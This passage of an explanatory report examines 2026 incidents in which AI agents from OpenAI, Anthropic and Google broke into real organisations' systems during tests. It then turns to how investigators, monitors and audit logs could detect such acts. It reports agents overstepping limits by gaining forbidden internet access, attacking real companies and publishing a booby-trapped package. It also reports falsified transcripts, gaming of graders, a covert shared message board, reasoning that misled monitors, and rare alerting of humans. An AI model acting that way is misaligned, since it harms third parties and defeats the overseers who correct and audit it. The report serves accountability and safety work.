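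For a third visit on 15 August, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simple text search for agents that had used the main message board. This brought the total to about 1,300. The investigators discovered only then that agents had falsified parts of at least 7 percent of the transcripts, apparently in small tests. They also found that a word that kept turning up in the messages was the name of an agent, usually the one that had organised much of the work. They had taken it for a phase of a joint project.

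A report written after two days would have used less than a third of the evidence and missed the falsified records. The early drafts may have helped prevent this, because OpenAI could see clearly from them what the investigators could not establish. OpenAI could have published at that point, but it chose to provide more data.

To check how complete the final set was, the investigators took 100 random messages and had an AI agent look for the author of each. It found the author, or the likely author, of 99. If agents missing from the set had written 5 percent of all messages, the chance of failing to trace at most one in 100 would be

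0.95¹⁰⁰ + 100 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹⁹ ≈ 3.7 percent.

So the investigators had good reason to believe that they had the transcripts of the agents that wrote more than 95 percent of the messages, if the AI had matched messages to agents correctly.

### AI agents as investigators

Nobody could have read all this material in six days. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. Suppose the average was two million, or about 1.5 million words (an assumption for illustration). At 250 words a minute, one transcript would take 100 hours, and 1,300 would take

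1,300 × 100 = 130,000 hours,

which is about 65 years of full-time work.

The investigators gave most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, using roughly $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators could only spot-check it, but they caught some serious mistakes. One agent left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one summary, it failed to make clear that an agent's action had been malicious and deceptive.

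Sol had also taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have detected any. They also worried that reading about agents working together might encourage Sol to cover for the other agents. Using another developer's model would have reduced this worry, but OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's model read its raw transcripts.

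This affects some findings much more than others. The investigators sorted messages by fixed text patterns, so anyone with the data could repeat the counts. The figure of 1,200 agents is close to the number of transcripts the text search returned. The figure of 700 attackers is less certain because it depends on Sol's classification of which agents took part.

The findings about motive are even less certain. Sol labelled the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and marked 97 of them as interested in how the test was scored. The investigators had no time to check these labels in detail. Even if the labels are correct, they describe only the reasoning the agents wrote down, which may not be what drove them.

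The findings that something rarely happened are the least reliable. Sol found only rare and weak signs that agents were trying to hide from humans, but an earlier Sol scan for deception had missed the falsified records. A scan that finds little is therefore only modest evidence that little happened.

### The remaining gaps

The investigators were candid about what they lacked, and each gap weakened particular findings.

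- The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no time stamps for individual actions. OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct these in the time available. The investigators estimated them from moments when an agent had happened to see the time. In a test, half the estimates were within about 12 seconds, but the worst was about nine hours out. The general course of the attack is therefore dependable, but some claims about which agent did something first are not.
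- Most transcripts lacked some activity, often because an agent's working environment had reset and wiped the latest part of the record. The investigators estimated that they had a bit over 90 percent of the activity on the message board. They also couldn't explain why many agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. They suspected that some outside process had ended the runs, so nobody can tell how far those agents would have gone.
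- They had no access to the experimental model. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a reasonable precaution, but it ruled out the kind of rerun that could have tested Lemkin's agent.
- OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report apart from a general account of its scope and terms. It allowed 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, although the private version had over 100, so readers have to trust paraphrases of the rest. It also removed some details of how it had trained and used the experimental model.
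- Because the adequacy of OpenAI's safeguards was out of scope, the report can't tell a reader whether ordinary precautions would have prevented the attack.

OpenAI's right to redact the report did less damage than it might have, because the investigators stated at the top that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. If OpenAI had cut something important and refused to let them describe the cut, the investigators could have withheld or changed that statement.

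### What OpenAI's report adds

OpenAI published its own technical report on 26 August, the same day as the review. OpenAI's report is 37 pages long and the review is 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand and did not check its claims.

Its most valuable part covers the weeks before the attack. By 12 May, agents in training had begun leaving notes for each other on the shared service. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using this message board and gaining internet access it wasn't supposed to have. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents in an ExploitGym run that were using the service as a message board. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

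On 4 July the agents' activity knocked the service offline. Responders then found that somebody had gained administrator access to it, and OpenAI later traced this access to the agents. OpenAI rebuilt the service, fixed the weakness it had found and resumed the tests on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others.

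People at OpenAI read the alert of 27 June, investigated it and understood a good deal of what was happening, whereas nobody at Knight read the 97 emails. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents didn't know in early July about the message board or its significance. That may well be true, but it would mean that the information stopped somewhere between the staff on call and those leaders. OpenAI reports the advice not to stop the run but not the reasons for it, so a reader can't judge whether the advice was sensible at the time.

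OpenAI also searched its training records for the origins of the behaviour. In at least one of the training runs behind the experimental model, agents probed off-limits systems more often as training went on, and OpenAI's automated scoring sometimes rewarded them for it. Impossible tasks also mattered. The 198 ExploitGym tasks that no model had ever solved were 22 percent of the benchmark's 898 tasks, but 93 percent of those that agents discussed on the message board.

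Outsiders can be fairly confident about the break-in itself because Hugging Face had its own logs, where it found the address of OpenAI's internal service and an outside account that the agents had used. The security company CrowdStrike also helped OpenAI check its description of what the agents did, though CrowdStrike was working with OpenAI's lawyers.

No independent investigator has publicly confirmed the report's claims about what would have prevented the attack. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also says that the instructions and software it uses in its products can reduce its models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold, and that an automatic reviewer it offers customers would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

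These claims are plausible, but OpenAI made them knowing exactly what to look for. A monitor that flagged every run would also have caught this one. To judge OpenAI's monitor, an outsider would need to know how many false alarms it raises in a normal week and how well it detects misbehaviour that its designers had not already studied. Someone also has to act on the alert. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. Under that rule, the staff on call in June would probably have had to pause the run.

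### Where the two reports disagree

OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal the solutions to the tasks. Fortune (2026) gave much the same explanation in July when reporting on Hugging Face's own review. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked so that they could make cheating look legitimate. Sol labelled 100 agents, placing about 60 percent in this group and roughly 30 percent in a group mainly seeking solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The investigators said these motives were often hard to tell apart.

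The agents' motive matters for prevention. Keeping the answers off the internet might help if the agents wanted answers, but if they were trying to deceive a grader, they would still have had a reason to attack other systems. In their reasoning, the agents referred to the grader as a program that would read the transcripts for signs of cheating, but the investigators understood that OpenAI was not using one.

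The reports also differ on the falsified records. OpenAI says no attempt to falsify records that it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use, but the investigators found altered entries in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors use logs other than those transcripts. This needs an independent check because OpenAI plans to rely more on such monitors.

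### Whether the review was independent

Wijk and colleagues called the exercise an excellent precedent. They had received over a thousand unredacted transcripts within weeks of the attack, while OpenAI was still investigating, and had spoken in some depth with nine of its researchers. They took no payment apart from the computing credit.

A critic on the LessWrong page for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* praised the investigators' work but said it was not "truly independent". The critic argued that METR and Redwood depend on OpenAI's goodwill for access to future incidents, and that OpenAI gets good publicity from an "independent" investigation without the scrutiny of a real one.

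The investigators partly concede this. In a footnote they write that METR's work relies on good relationships with companies, and that they didn't want to discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. These considerations affected some of their decisions about drafting, editing and redactions, but the investigators stand by their conclusions. METR had worked on such terms before. When it reviewed OpenAI's safety tests for an earlier model, METR (2025) disclosed that a nondisclosure agreement had required it to submit its post to OpenAI for approval.

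The critic is right about the incentives, but disregarding the findings would be a mistake. The report is unflattering to OpenAI, and much of its detail about the agents' conduct is not in OpenAI's own report. The terms weakened the report mainly by limiting its questions. The three people involved were not allowed to ask whether the safeguards were adequate, so they couldn't embarrass OpenAI on that subject, however honest they were.

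The investigators only partly met Bovens's definition of a forum. They could question OpenAI, but they had no authority to judge its conduct or impose consequences, and OpenAI could have ended their access at any time. METR itself had proposed a more ambitious inquiry. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, it would also trace the behaviour back to training and test whether the developer's remedies would work, which could take weeks or months. METR sees narrower reviews as a way to get basic facts out sooner. This one did that fairly well, but it can't replace a full inquiry, which some people want a public body to carry out.

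### The dispute over "rogue" agents

Fortune called the attack a "rogue AI incident", and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the models' actions as "misaligned" with the goals of their tasks. In *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (2026), Nguyen, Meyer and two other writers on technology policy object to both words, arguing that they present a string of management failures as the independent act of a machine. People at OpenAI set the goals, loosened the rules for certain tests and decided to carry on after warnings. Enforcers who begin by asking why the model misbehaved may end up helping the company defend itself.

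They count 64 days of failures, from the first internal sighting on 26 May to 29 July, when OpenAI shut down the last active copy of a related model. They also find it telling that OpenAI fired three researchers who had raised alarms about its internal processes.

Their timeline has one important mistake. Under 27 June, the day of the alert that staff decided not to act on, it lists roughly 1,200 agents exchanging over 70,000 messages and files on the message board. Those figures describe a second board, which agents started on 8 July after OpenAI had wiped the first. Neither report gives the size of the board that staff saw in June. If it held a few dozen notes, letting the run continue would have been a more understandable error. OpenAI's decision to resume the tests on 7 July is harder to defend, because by then it knew somebody had taken over the service.

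Others think the models' behaviour needs explaining too. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) say better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. OpenAI called the incident a failure of alignment as much as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the three investigators, speaking personally, called the incident a "major warning shot".

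The dates support this view. OpenAI brought the rebuilt service online early on 6 July, and less than 47 hours later agents had found another way to reach the internet. If a company closes only the holes its agents have already used, the agents can keep finding new ones.

Management failures don't explain some of the behaviour in the transcripts. Many agents wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but very few held back. The investigators had Sol search all the transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human. It found between three and six, and none of them went on to do it.

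The two sides disagree less than they seem to. OpenAI's own account of why the models behaved this way leads back to decisions by people, who chose what to reward in training and how long to let agents work on tasks that nobody had shown to be possible. Evidence about the models could also help prove a case against the company. If OpenAI's staff had seen agents break out of their test environment in May, the company would find it difficult to argue that nobody could have foreseen the July attack. Under California's new law, at least, calling the agents "rogue" would not be a defence in itself.

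Nguyen and colleagues are right that an official inquiry should start with the company and its managers, because a regulator can question managers and penalise a company but can't usefully hold an agent to account. But engineers who want to prevent the next attack have to understand the models.

### The official inquiries

By 3 November, according to Nguyen and colleagues, the incident had become the subject of inquiries by:

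- a US Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley
- the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for consumer protection and competition, whose investigation also covers Anthropic
- a coalition of state attorneys general
- the attorneys general of California, Alabama, Montana and Florida.

California's attorney general has served a subpoena, which a company can't refuse, though it could have refused to work with METR. Investigators with this power could ask about what the review left out. They would need to know what the team that noticed the agents in May reported, and to whom. They would also need to see the notes behind the advice of 27 June, and to find out who approved the restart on 7 July and what information that person had. These facts are more likely to be in emails, incident tickets and staff testimony than in the agents' transcripts.

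They would also have to show that OpenAI broke a legal duty. The SEC had an easier task with Knight because it could apply the Market Access Rule. Whether any law required OpenAI to report the incident is a separate question.

In early November, Nguyen and colleagues noted that nearly everything the public knew still came from four sources: OpenAI's report, a talk by its security researchers, the METR and Redwood review, and Hugging Face's own account. OpenAI produced two of these and had the right to redact a third.

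## Unauthorised agent actions found weeks or months later

Two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching the transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests for anything similar. By the next day, 24 July 2026, it had found that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The earliest case dated from April, so Anthropic had stored the evidence of it for roughly three months before anyone noticed.

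### Three break-ins in 141,006 runs

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. An AI agent searched these runs. The break-ins happened in six of them, all in test environments built by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks.

In these tests, the model has to break into a fictional company's machines and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but Claude did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

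- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the fictional target's name. It took login credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of live data. Each time, it eventually recognised in its reasoning that the company was real, and carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped package on PyPI, the public registry for software written in Python. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from it to get further into that company's infrastructure.
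- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic contacted the three organisations on 27 July. Neither of the two it managed to reach had noticed the break-in.

In August, while gathering material for an independent review by METR, Anthropic found transcripts that the agent's search had missed. They revealed a fourth break-in, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried out in January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to security. It explained in September that a first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and that Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts it flagged. This wider search found the same four break-ins and nothing else as serious.

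### Visa forms and a false police tip

Anthropic then looked for less serious cases and disclosed several on 9 October. In a test on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 came across a police website's appeal for information about a murder in Philadelphia and submitted a tip saying, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area," according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*. The website's spam filter caught the tip before detectives saw it. Anthropic said Claude seemed to be writing example content rather than trying to mislead anyone.

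Claude models had also filed 20 visa applications on a live State Department website. All were incomplete, so the department didn't process them. A department official dated 19 of them to August 2025 and one to May 2026, according to PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026). Anthropic described a model that couldn't use a practice version of a government form, so it found the real website and submitted the form there. This may explain some of the visa applications, but Anthropic didn't name the agency.

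### The Medicare statistics portal

On 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health agency. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI told the government that the agent had read parts of the portal's program files and settings and created a small test file on the server. The company said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records.

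The timeline is unusually detailed because the government tabled nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament on 23 November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* summarises them. OpenAI had documented the incident internally by 12 August, after a review of "billions" of agent runs. At 2:42 a.m. on 10 September, Australian time, it emailed an address that Services Australia, which runs Medicare, provides for security tips from the public. Staff first saw the email about 36 hours later, in a daily check of the inbox. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office heard about the incident on 19 September.

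At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised. He said OpenAI had waited to understand more of the facts, and had since learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information". He also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

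The committee was roughly a forum in Bovens's sense, and the government was considering whether the breach had violated Australian law. But the committee could question Kwon about the portal only because OpenAI had searched its own records and reported the result.

### Google's Gemini

On 18 September Google confirmed that in May a Gemini model had broken into three real companies' systems, also during tests by Irregular. In one run the model guessed passwords, and in two others it used login details it had found in public code repositories. According to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said the three companies "were made aware", but she gave no date.

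Irregular had told Google about the break-ins at the end of July, but Google said nothing publicly until *The Wall Street Journal* asked. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL's Gemini Breached Three Real Companies During Cybersecurity Test, Says Report* reports Google's argument that it had no need to disclose them because they did no harm and the model stopped each time it identified a target as real. Google compared the episode to a bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find and report security flaws. The comparison is weak because companies with such programmes invite people to look for flaws, and these three had not.

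The fact that the model stopped also doesn't show that it would reliably stop again. Anthropic's research model had stopped too, and in July Anthropic cited this as grounds for cautious optimism. But when Anthropic later reran the model from points in the same transcript, it usually kept attacking. Gemini may be more reliable, but three runs are too few to show that.

### How long each discovery took

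The last row of the table is a comparison case, a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which staff noticed the problem within days.

| Incident | Act | Found | Affected party told | Public told | Found by | Days from act to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 visa applications (Claude) | August 2025, day unknown | Late September 2026 | 8 October 2026 | 9 October 2026 | Anthropic | 403 to 433 |
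| Fourth break-in (Claude Opus 4.6) | January 2026, day unknown | August, day unknown | Unknown | September | Anthropic | Unknown |
| First three break-ins (Claude) | Earliest in April, day unknown | 24 July | 27 July for two, third unknown | 30 July | Anthropic | 88 to 117 for an April break-in |
| One visa application (Claude) | May, day unknown | Late September | 8 October | 9 October | Anthropic | 130 to 160 |
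| Three break-ins (Gemini) | May, days unknown | By the end of July | Unknown | 18 September | Irregular, apparently | Unknown |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI agent) | 19 June, Australian time | By 12 August | 10 September | Late September, day unknown | OpenAI | 83 |
| False police tip (Claude) | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | By 9 October | Anthropic | 81 |
| AISI test (OpenAI and Anthropic models) | 25 to 28 July | 28 July | Unknown | 4 August | AISI | Unknown |

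Where the dates are known, most of the delay was the time taken to discover the actions, but some came after discovery. OpenAI had known about the Medicare breach for at least 29 days when it emailed Services Australia, and Anthropic took nine days to tell the Philadelphia police about a tip that was plainly false. The Australian government also contributed to the delay in informing the public. On 18 September, the head of cybersecurity at Services Australia wrote that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without mutual agreement.

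The companies' statements support the dates of the first three Claude break-ins, and government documents support the Medicare dates. The police and visa dates come from officials, but were reported by PJ Media, an opinion site. Those dates are consistent with a White House statement that Anthropic discovered these cases in late September. Google's statement confirms the May date but not when Google learned of the break-ins.

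Press accounts that relied on Irregular are less dependable. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the incidents at Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all happened in May and that Irregular told the companies about them in late July. But Anthropic dates its earliest break-ins to January and April, and says it found the first three itself and then told Irregular. OpenAI does confirm that Irregular notified it on 29 July, two days after Irregular heard from Anthropic. Anthropic's search therefore probably also led to the discovery of the other companies' cases.

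The number of incidents is uncertain too. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the problem to a single test scenario, whereas Anthropic describes three. The Record pointed out that Irregular has never given a total.

### Why nobody read the logs

Before a model's release, Irregular runs thousands of simulations, usually within two or three days. Break-ins occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, often hundreds of steps into a run. Anthropic's figure is similar, at six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500.

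Such rare events easily escape spot checks. In Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company admitted that it had generally run automated checks on only a sample of test transcripts after the fact. It doesn't give the size of the sample. If it was 1 percent, the chance that it included even one of the six runs was

1 − 0.99⁶ ≈ 5.9 percent.

A sample of 10 percent would still have missed all six more than half the time.

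Ordinary security alarms wouldn't have helped much either, because they detect signs of hacking, and the model is supposed to hack in these tests. Irregular says existing monitors flag most of what a model legitimately does in a test. Even a much better monitor that wrongly flagged 1 percent of Anthropic's runs would have raised about 1,400 false alarms along with the six real ones.

A simpler alert for any contact with an outside address could have worked. If a test should have no internet connection, such contact is a fault, whatever the model is trying to do. But Anthropic believed its tests were sealed, so it had little reason to set up this alert. It has since built a monitor that blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person when a model unexpectedly gets internet access.

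AISI had deliberately given the models internet access, so it couldn't have used this rule. AISI's security monitoring instead detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the test began, and staff contained the activity within about an hour, according to OpenAI (2026).

The evidence was also split between organisations. Anthropic had the transcripts and had told Claude in the prompt that it was offline, while Irregular ran the machines, which were online. Someone who compared the prompt with the network settings would have seen the contradiction, but each company seems to have relied on the other. The victims also had logs. Services Australia used its logs to check OpenAI's account of the Medicare breach, but only after its staff learned from the email what to look for.

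### What automated reading adds and misses

As in the Hugging Face review, AI models read material that people had no time to read. OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data with its models. A regulator or a victim could hardly afford that, even with access to the transcripts.

These searches find only what their designers chose to look for, in the records they included. Anthropic's first search covered only cybersecurity tests, so it couldn't have found the false police tip, which Claude had sent five days before the search began.

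A model's written reasoning can also mislead an automated monitor. Anthropic tested a new monitor, which reads models' reasoning after a run, on the break-ins the company already knew about. The monitor missed the Mythos 5 case because the model repeatedly claimed to be in a simulation, which led the monitor to conclude that no real harm was occurring. An alert based on network connections would be harder to mislead this way.

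Anthropic's own staff had made much the same mistake. In July they attributed the break-ins mainly to faulty test environments, partly because Claude kept writing that the internet was simulated. They later edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the internet was real, then reran the model from that point. The model acknowledged more often that it might do real harm, but it still took offensive actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that Claude's reasoning had been biased towards continuing, and that the company should not have made strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude wrote. Unlike the outside investigators in the Hugging Face case, Anthropic still had a working copy of the model to test.

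### How much credit the companies deserve

The companies can reasonably claim credit, because most of these incidents might never have been discovered without their searches. The victims generally hadn't noticed anything. Anthropic published its first findings within a week of starting to look and urged other developers to do the same. It also gave METR wide access to its transcripts and staff for an independent investigation. OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations of incidents, and its executives told the Sydney hearing that they would welcome mandatory reporting. If companies are only punished for disclosing incidents, one that never searches its records will look safer than one that does.

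OpenAI now monitors training in real time, which Kwon said had let it warn the New South Wales state government about another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

Members of Congress pointed out in a letter released by the Office of Rep. Casar that Anthropic began its search only after OpenAI had disclosed a similar failure, and criticised it for withholding information they had asked for. Other disclosures, including Google's, came only after journalists started asking. OpenAI's agents had also taken over a German wiki site to use as a message board, which OpenAI confirmed only after Reuters reported it. Employees told Reuters they had known for weeks and executives had pressed them to keep quiet, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone and said such incidents called for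 more transparency.

The companies deserve credit for searching, but that doesn't excuse how long they took to disclose what they found. Voluntary disclosure also lets each company decide what is serious enough to report. Google didn't disclose three break-ins because it saw no harm in them, while Anthropic reported a tip even though a spam filter had blocked it. On 9 October the White House said that notifying affected parties was "not optional" for AI companies, but it didn't say what would happen to a company that failed to do so.

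## Proposals for better records of what agents do

The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had about 1,300 transcripts but no time stamps for individual actions, and agents had falsified parts of some transcripts. OpenAI could have prevented much of this by recording its agents' actions differently. Researchers and government agencies have proposed what such records should contain and how to protect them.

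### What an investigator needs

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) start from the possible causes of an incident and work out which records would reveal each one. The cause may lie in the system, such as its training or its developer's standing instructions, or in the context, meaning the task, tools and information the agent had on that occasion. The agent may also make what they call a cognitive error, such as overlooking or misreading an input. They use this term only for visible faults in what an agent does and don't assume that it thinks as people do.

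Their main example is EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported and Microsoft fixed. An attacker could email hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. The public advisories describe the attack but don't establish why Copilot complied. It may have mistaken the hidden text for a request from its user, or recognized it as malicious and obeyed anyway. The software around the model also failed to filter out the email or stop the data from leaving. Each explanation calls for a different repair, so an outsider without the logs can't tell whether Microsoft's repair was enough.

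Ezell and colleagues ask for activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about tools. An activity log should record all the inputs and outputs of the model and of the agent's other parts, such as its filters and harness. For example, a coding agent may fail to fix a bug because its harness passed on only some of the error messages, and someone who read only the agent's final answer might blame the model.

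*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggests combining logs from several agents to trace how a malfunction spreads from one to another, or to spot agents communicating in ways they shouldn't. Anyone reading only one agent's log would have learned little about the message board that OpenAI's agents shared.

System documentation covers the exact version of the model, how the developer trained it and what has changed since the previous version. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The cause was a change to its standing instructions, which are separate from what users type. OpenAI had a harder case a month earlier, when an update caused GPT-4o to flatter its users. OpenAI thought that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, might have combined to cause this. To test such an idea, an investigator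 needs the list of changes and access to the model. The reruns that could have tested Lemkin's agent would also have required access to the model.

A tool failure can look like bad judgement by the agent. For example, a shop's support agent may normally base its advice on a customer's past orders but give generic advice when the order system rejects its request because it has made too many. A record of the rejected request would show the cause. Ezell and colleagues also want records of how the agent got access to each tool and what state the tool was in before and after use, such as the contents of a shopping cart. Users hold some of this information, so developers may have to ask them for it.

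An incident report would include only the less sensitive material, such as the model version and a redacted log. Developers would keep the complete logs for investigators who ask. Ezell and colleagues suggest a default storage period that developers extend when an incident needs investigating. They also suggest allowing longer storage for higher-risk uses, such as when an agent helps with financial decisions.

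Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default in 2025. That period is good for privacy but too short for the kind of incident that came to light in 2026. Anthropic took more than two months to find the false police tip and more than a year to find most of the visa applications. It could not have found either if it had deleted the transcripts after 30 days. Extending the period once somebody reports an incident doesn't help if nobody notices the incident within those 30 days.

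### Five properties of an auditable agent

A company can keep a great many logs and still be unable to answer a simple question about one action. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, imagine an office agent that reads customer records and then emails somebody information that it shouldn't have disclosed. They list five properties that an agent system needs before a reviewer can reach a defensible verdict:

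- Action recoverability: the record includes every action that matters, in enough detail to reconstruct it. A log that shows a database query but not what the agent asked for or received is not enough.
- Lifecycle coverage: the record includes failed attempts, retries, approvals and handovers. If a filter blocked the agent's first email and the agent reworded it, a log of only the second email would make this look like routine work.
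- Policy checkability: a reviewer can tell from the record whether the agent broke a particular rule.
- Responsibility attribution: the record links the action to everyone and everything behind it, such as the user who made the request, the agent that passed it on and the agent that carried it out.
- Evidence integrity: a reviewer can detect later changes to the record.

When a reviewer checks whether an agent followed a rule, the record may show that it complied, show that it broke the rule, or be insufficient to tell. Nian and colleagues prove that if a rule depends on a field the log omits, no amount of other logging will settle whether the agent complied. They admit the result isn't deep, but it is a good reason to write the rules before designing the log.

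They support their case with three tools they built. One scanned six open-source agent projects and reported 617 security weaknesses, 64 percent of them involving tools that accepted the model's input without checking it. The scan counted security flaws rather than missing records. They argue that a system with such flaws is unlikely to produce trustworthy evidence, which is plausible but makes the scan only indirect support for their case.

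Aegis, the second tool, intercepts each tool call before it runs. It allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review, and writes a protected record of the decision. In tests, it blocked all 48 attacks in a hand-picked set and wrongly flagged 1.2 percent of 500 harmless calls. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds per call, or less than two seconds over a task of 200 calls, so companies have little reason to object that such records would slow their agents down. False alarms are more of a nuisance, since at the test rate Aegis would wrongly interrupt the same task about 2.4 times. Aegis also recorded which agent made a call, but not the full chain of people and agents behind it.

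The last tool is meant to identify which agent wrote what when no logs survive. It slightly alters each agent's choice of words in a pattern detectable only with the right key. In groups of four to six agents, it matched 82 to 87 percent of the tokens to the right agent. On a related measure, it scored only 22 to 24 percent after the researchers removed every agent's identity from the material. That might give an investigator a lead, but it wouldn't prove much. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet demonstrated all five properties together on one working system.

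### A record of one action

Suppose again that an airline's booking agent cancels the wrong passenger's ticket. A good record of the cancellation might look like this (all the details are invented):

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Action number | 5518-2 |
| Who authorised it | Maria Okafor, logged in to her account, by a message at 14:01:37 |
| Model and version | Model version 4.2, harness version 31, airline instructions of 3 March |
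| Inputs | Her request to cancel "my Friday flight", and a search result listing two passengers called M. Okafor |
| Tool call | Cancel booking K7Q2MD and refund £184 |
| Limit in force | Refund policy 12: ask the customer to confirm every cancellation, and get staff approval for refunds over £250 |
| Confirmation | Not requested |
| Result | The reservation system cancelled the booking and issued the refund |
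| Time | 14:02:09 UTC |

A reviewer who looked up K7Q2MD would find that it belonged to the other M. Okafor. The record also shows that the airline required confirmation and that the agent didn't ask for it. If the log had no field for confirmation, the reviewer couldn't tell whether the agent had skipped the question or the log hadn't recorded it. The limit on refunds worked as designed, but it didn't prevent the mistake because the refund was under £250.

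No company can produce this record alone. The agent's developer has to build the logging, including a way for users to inspect what the agent did for them. The airline, as the deployer, has to add its own refund policy, protect the log from changes and set up alerts. If agents from several companies work together, whoever runs the software that coordinates them has to keep their records linked.

The passenger who lost her seat needs much less than this. Shi and DiFranzo suggest that an affected person may need only the action that involved her, the authority the agent claimed for it, the organisation responsible and a way to have it corrected. If she complains, staff could use the action number to find the full record.

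### How a hash chain reveals a changed entry

The airline holds the log, and somebody there might want to change it after a complaint. A hash-chained log makes such changes detectable. It uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short code called a fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, but changing one letter gives a completely different one. SHA-256, the function Aegis uses, produces fingerprints of 64 characters, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that share one.

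Each new entry includes the fingerprint of the entry before it:

fingerprint of entry = hash(text of entry + fingerprint of previous entry).

Here are three entries, with invented four-character fingerprints:

| Entry | Text | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:02:05, agent finds booking K7Q2MD | 0000 | 8c1f |
| 2 | 14:02:09, agent cancels K7Q2MD without asking | 8c1f | 3ae7 |
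| 3 | 14:02:10, agent refunds £184 | 3ae7 | b052 |

Now suppose an employee changes "without asking" in entry 2 to "after customer confirms".

1. A reviewer recalculates the fingerprint of entry 2 and gets 91d4. The log has 3ae7, so somebody has changed the entry.
2. A more careful employee also replaces 3ae7 with 91d4 in entry 2. But entry 3 still gives 3ae7 as the previous fingerprint, so the two entries no longer match.
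3. The employee corrects entry 3 as well. This changes what goes into its own fingerprint, which becomes e6a8 instead of b052.
4. The employee stores e6a8, and the whole chain is consistent again. The reviewer can detect this only by comparing it with a copy of b052 that the employee couldn't reach.

A computer could rebuild even a very long chain fairly quickly, so it is essential to keep a copy of the latest fingerprint outside the airline. The airline could send one to a regulator every minute without revealing anything readable about its passengers. The regulator could also use the copy to detect whether somebody had cut entries off the end of the log, which the chain alone would not reveal.

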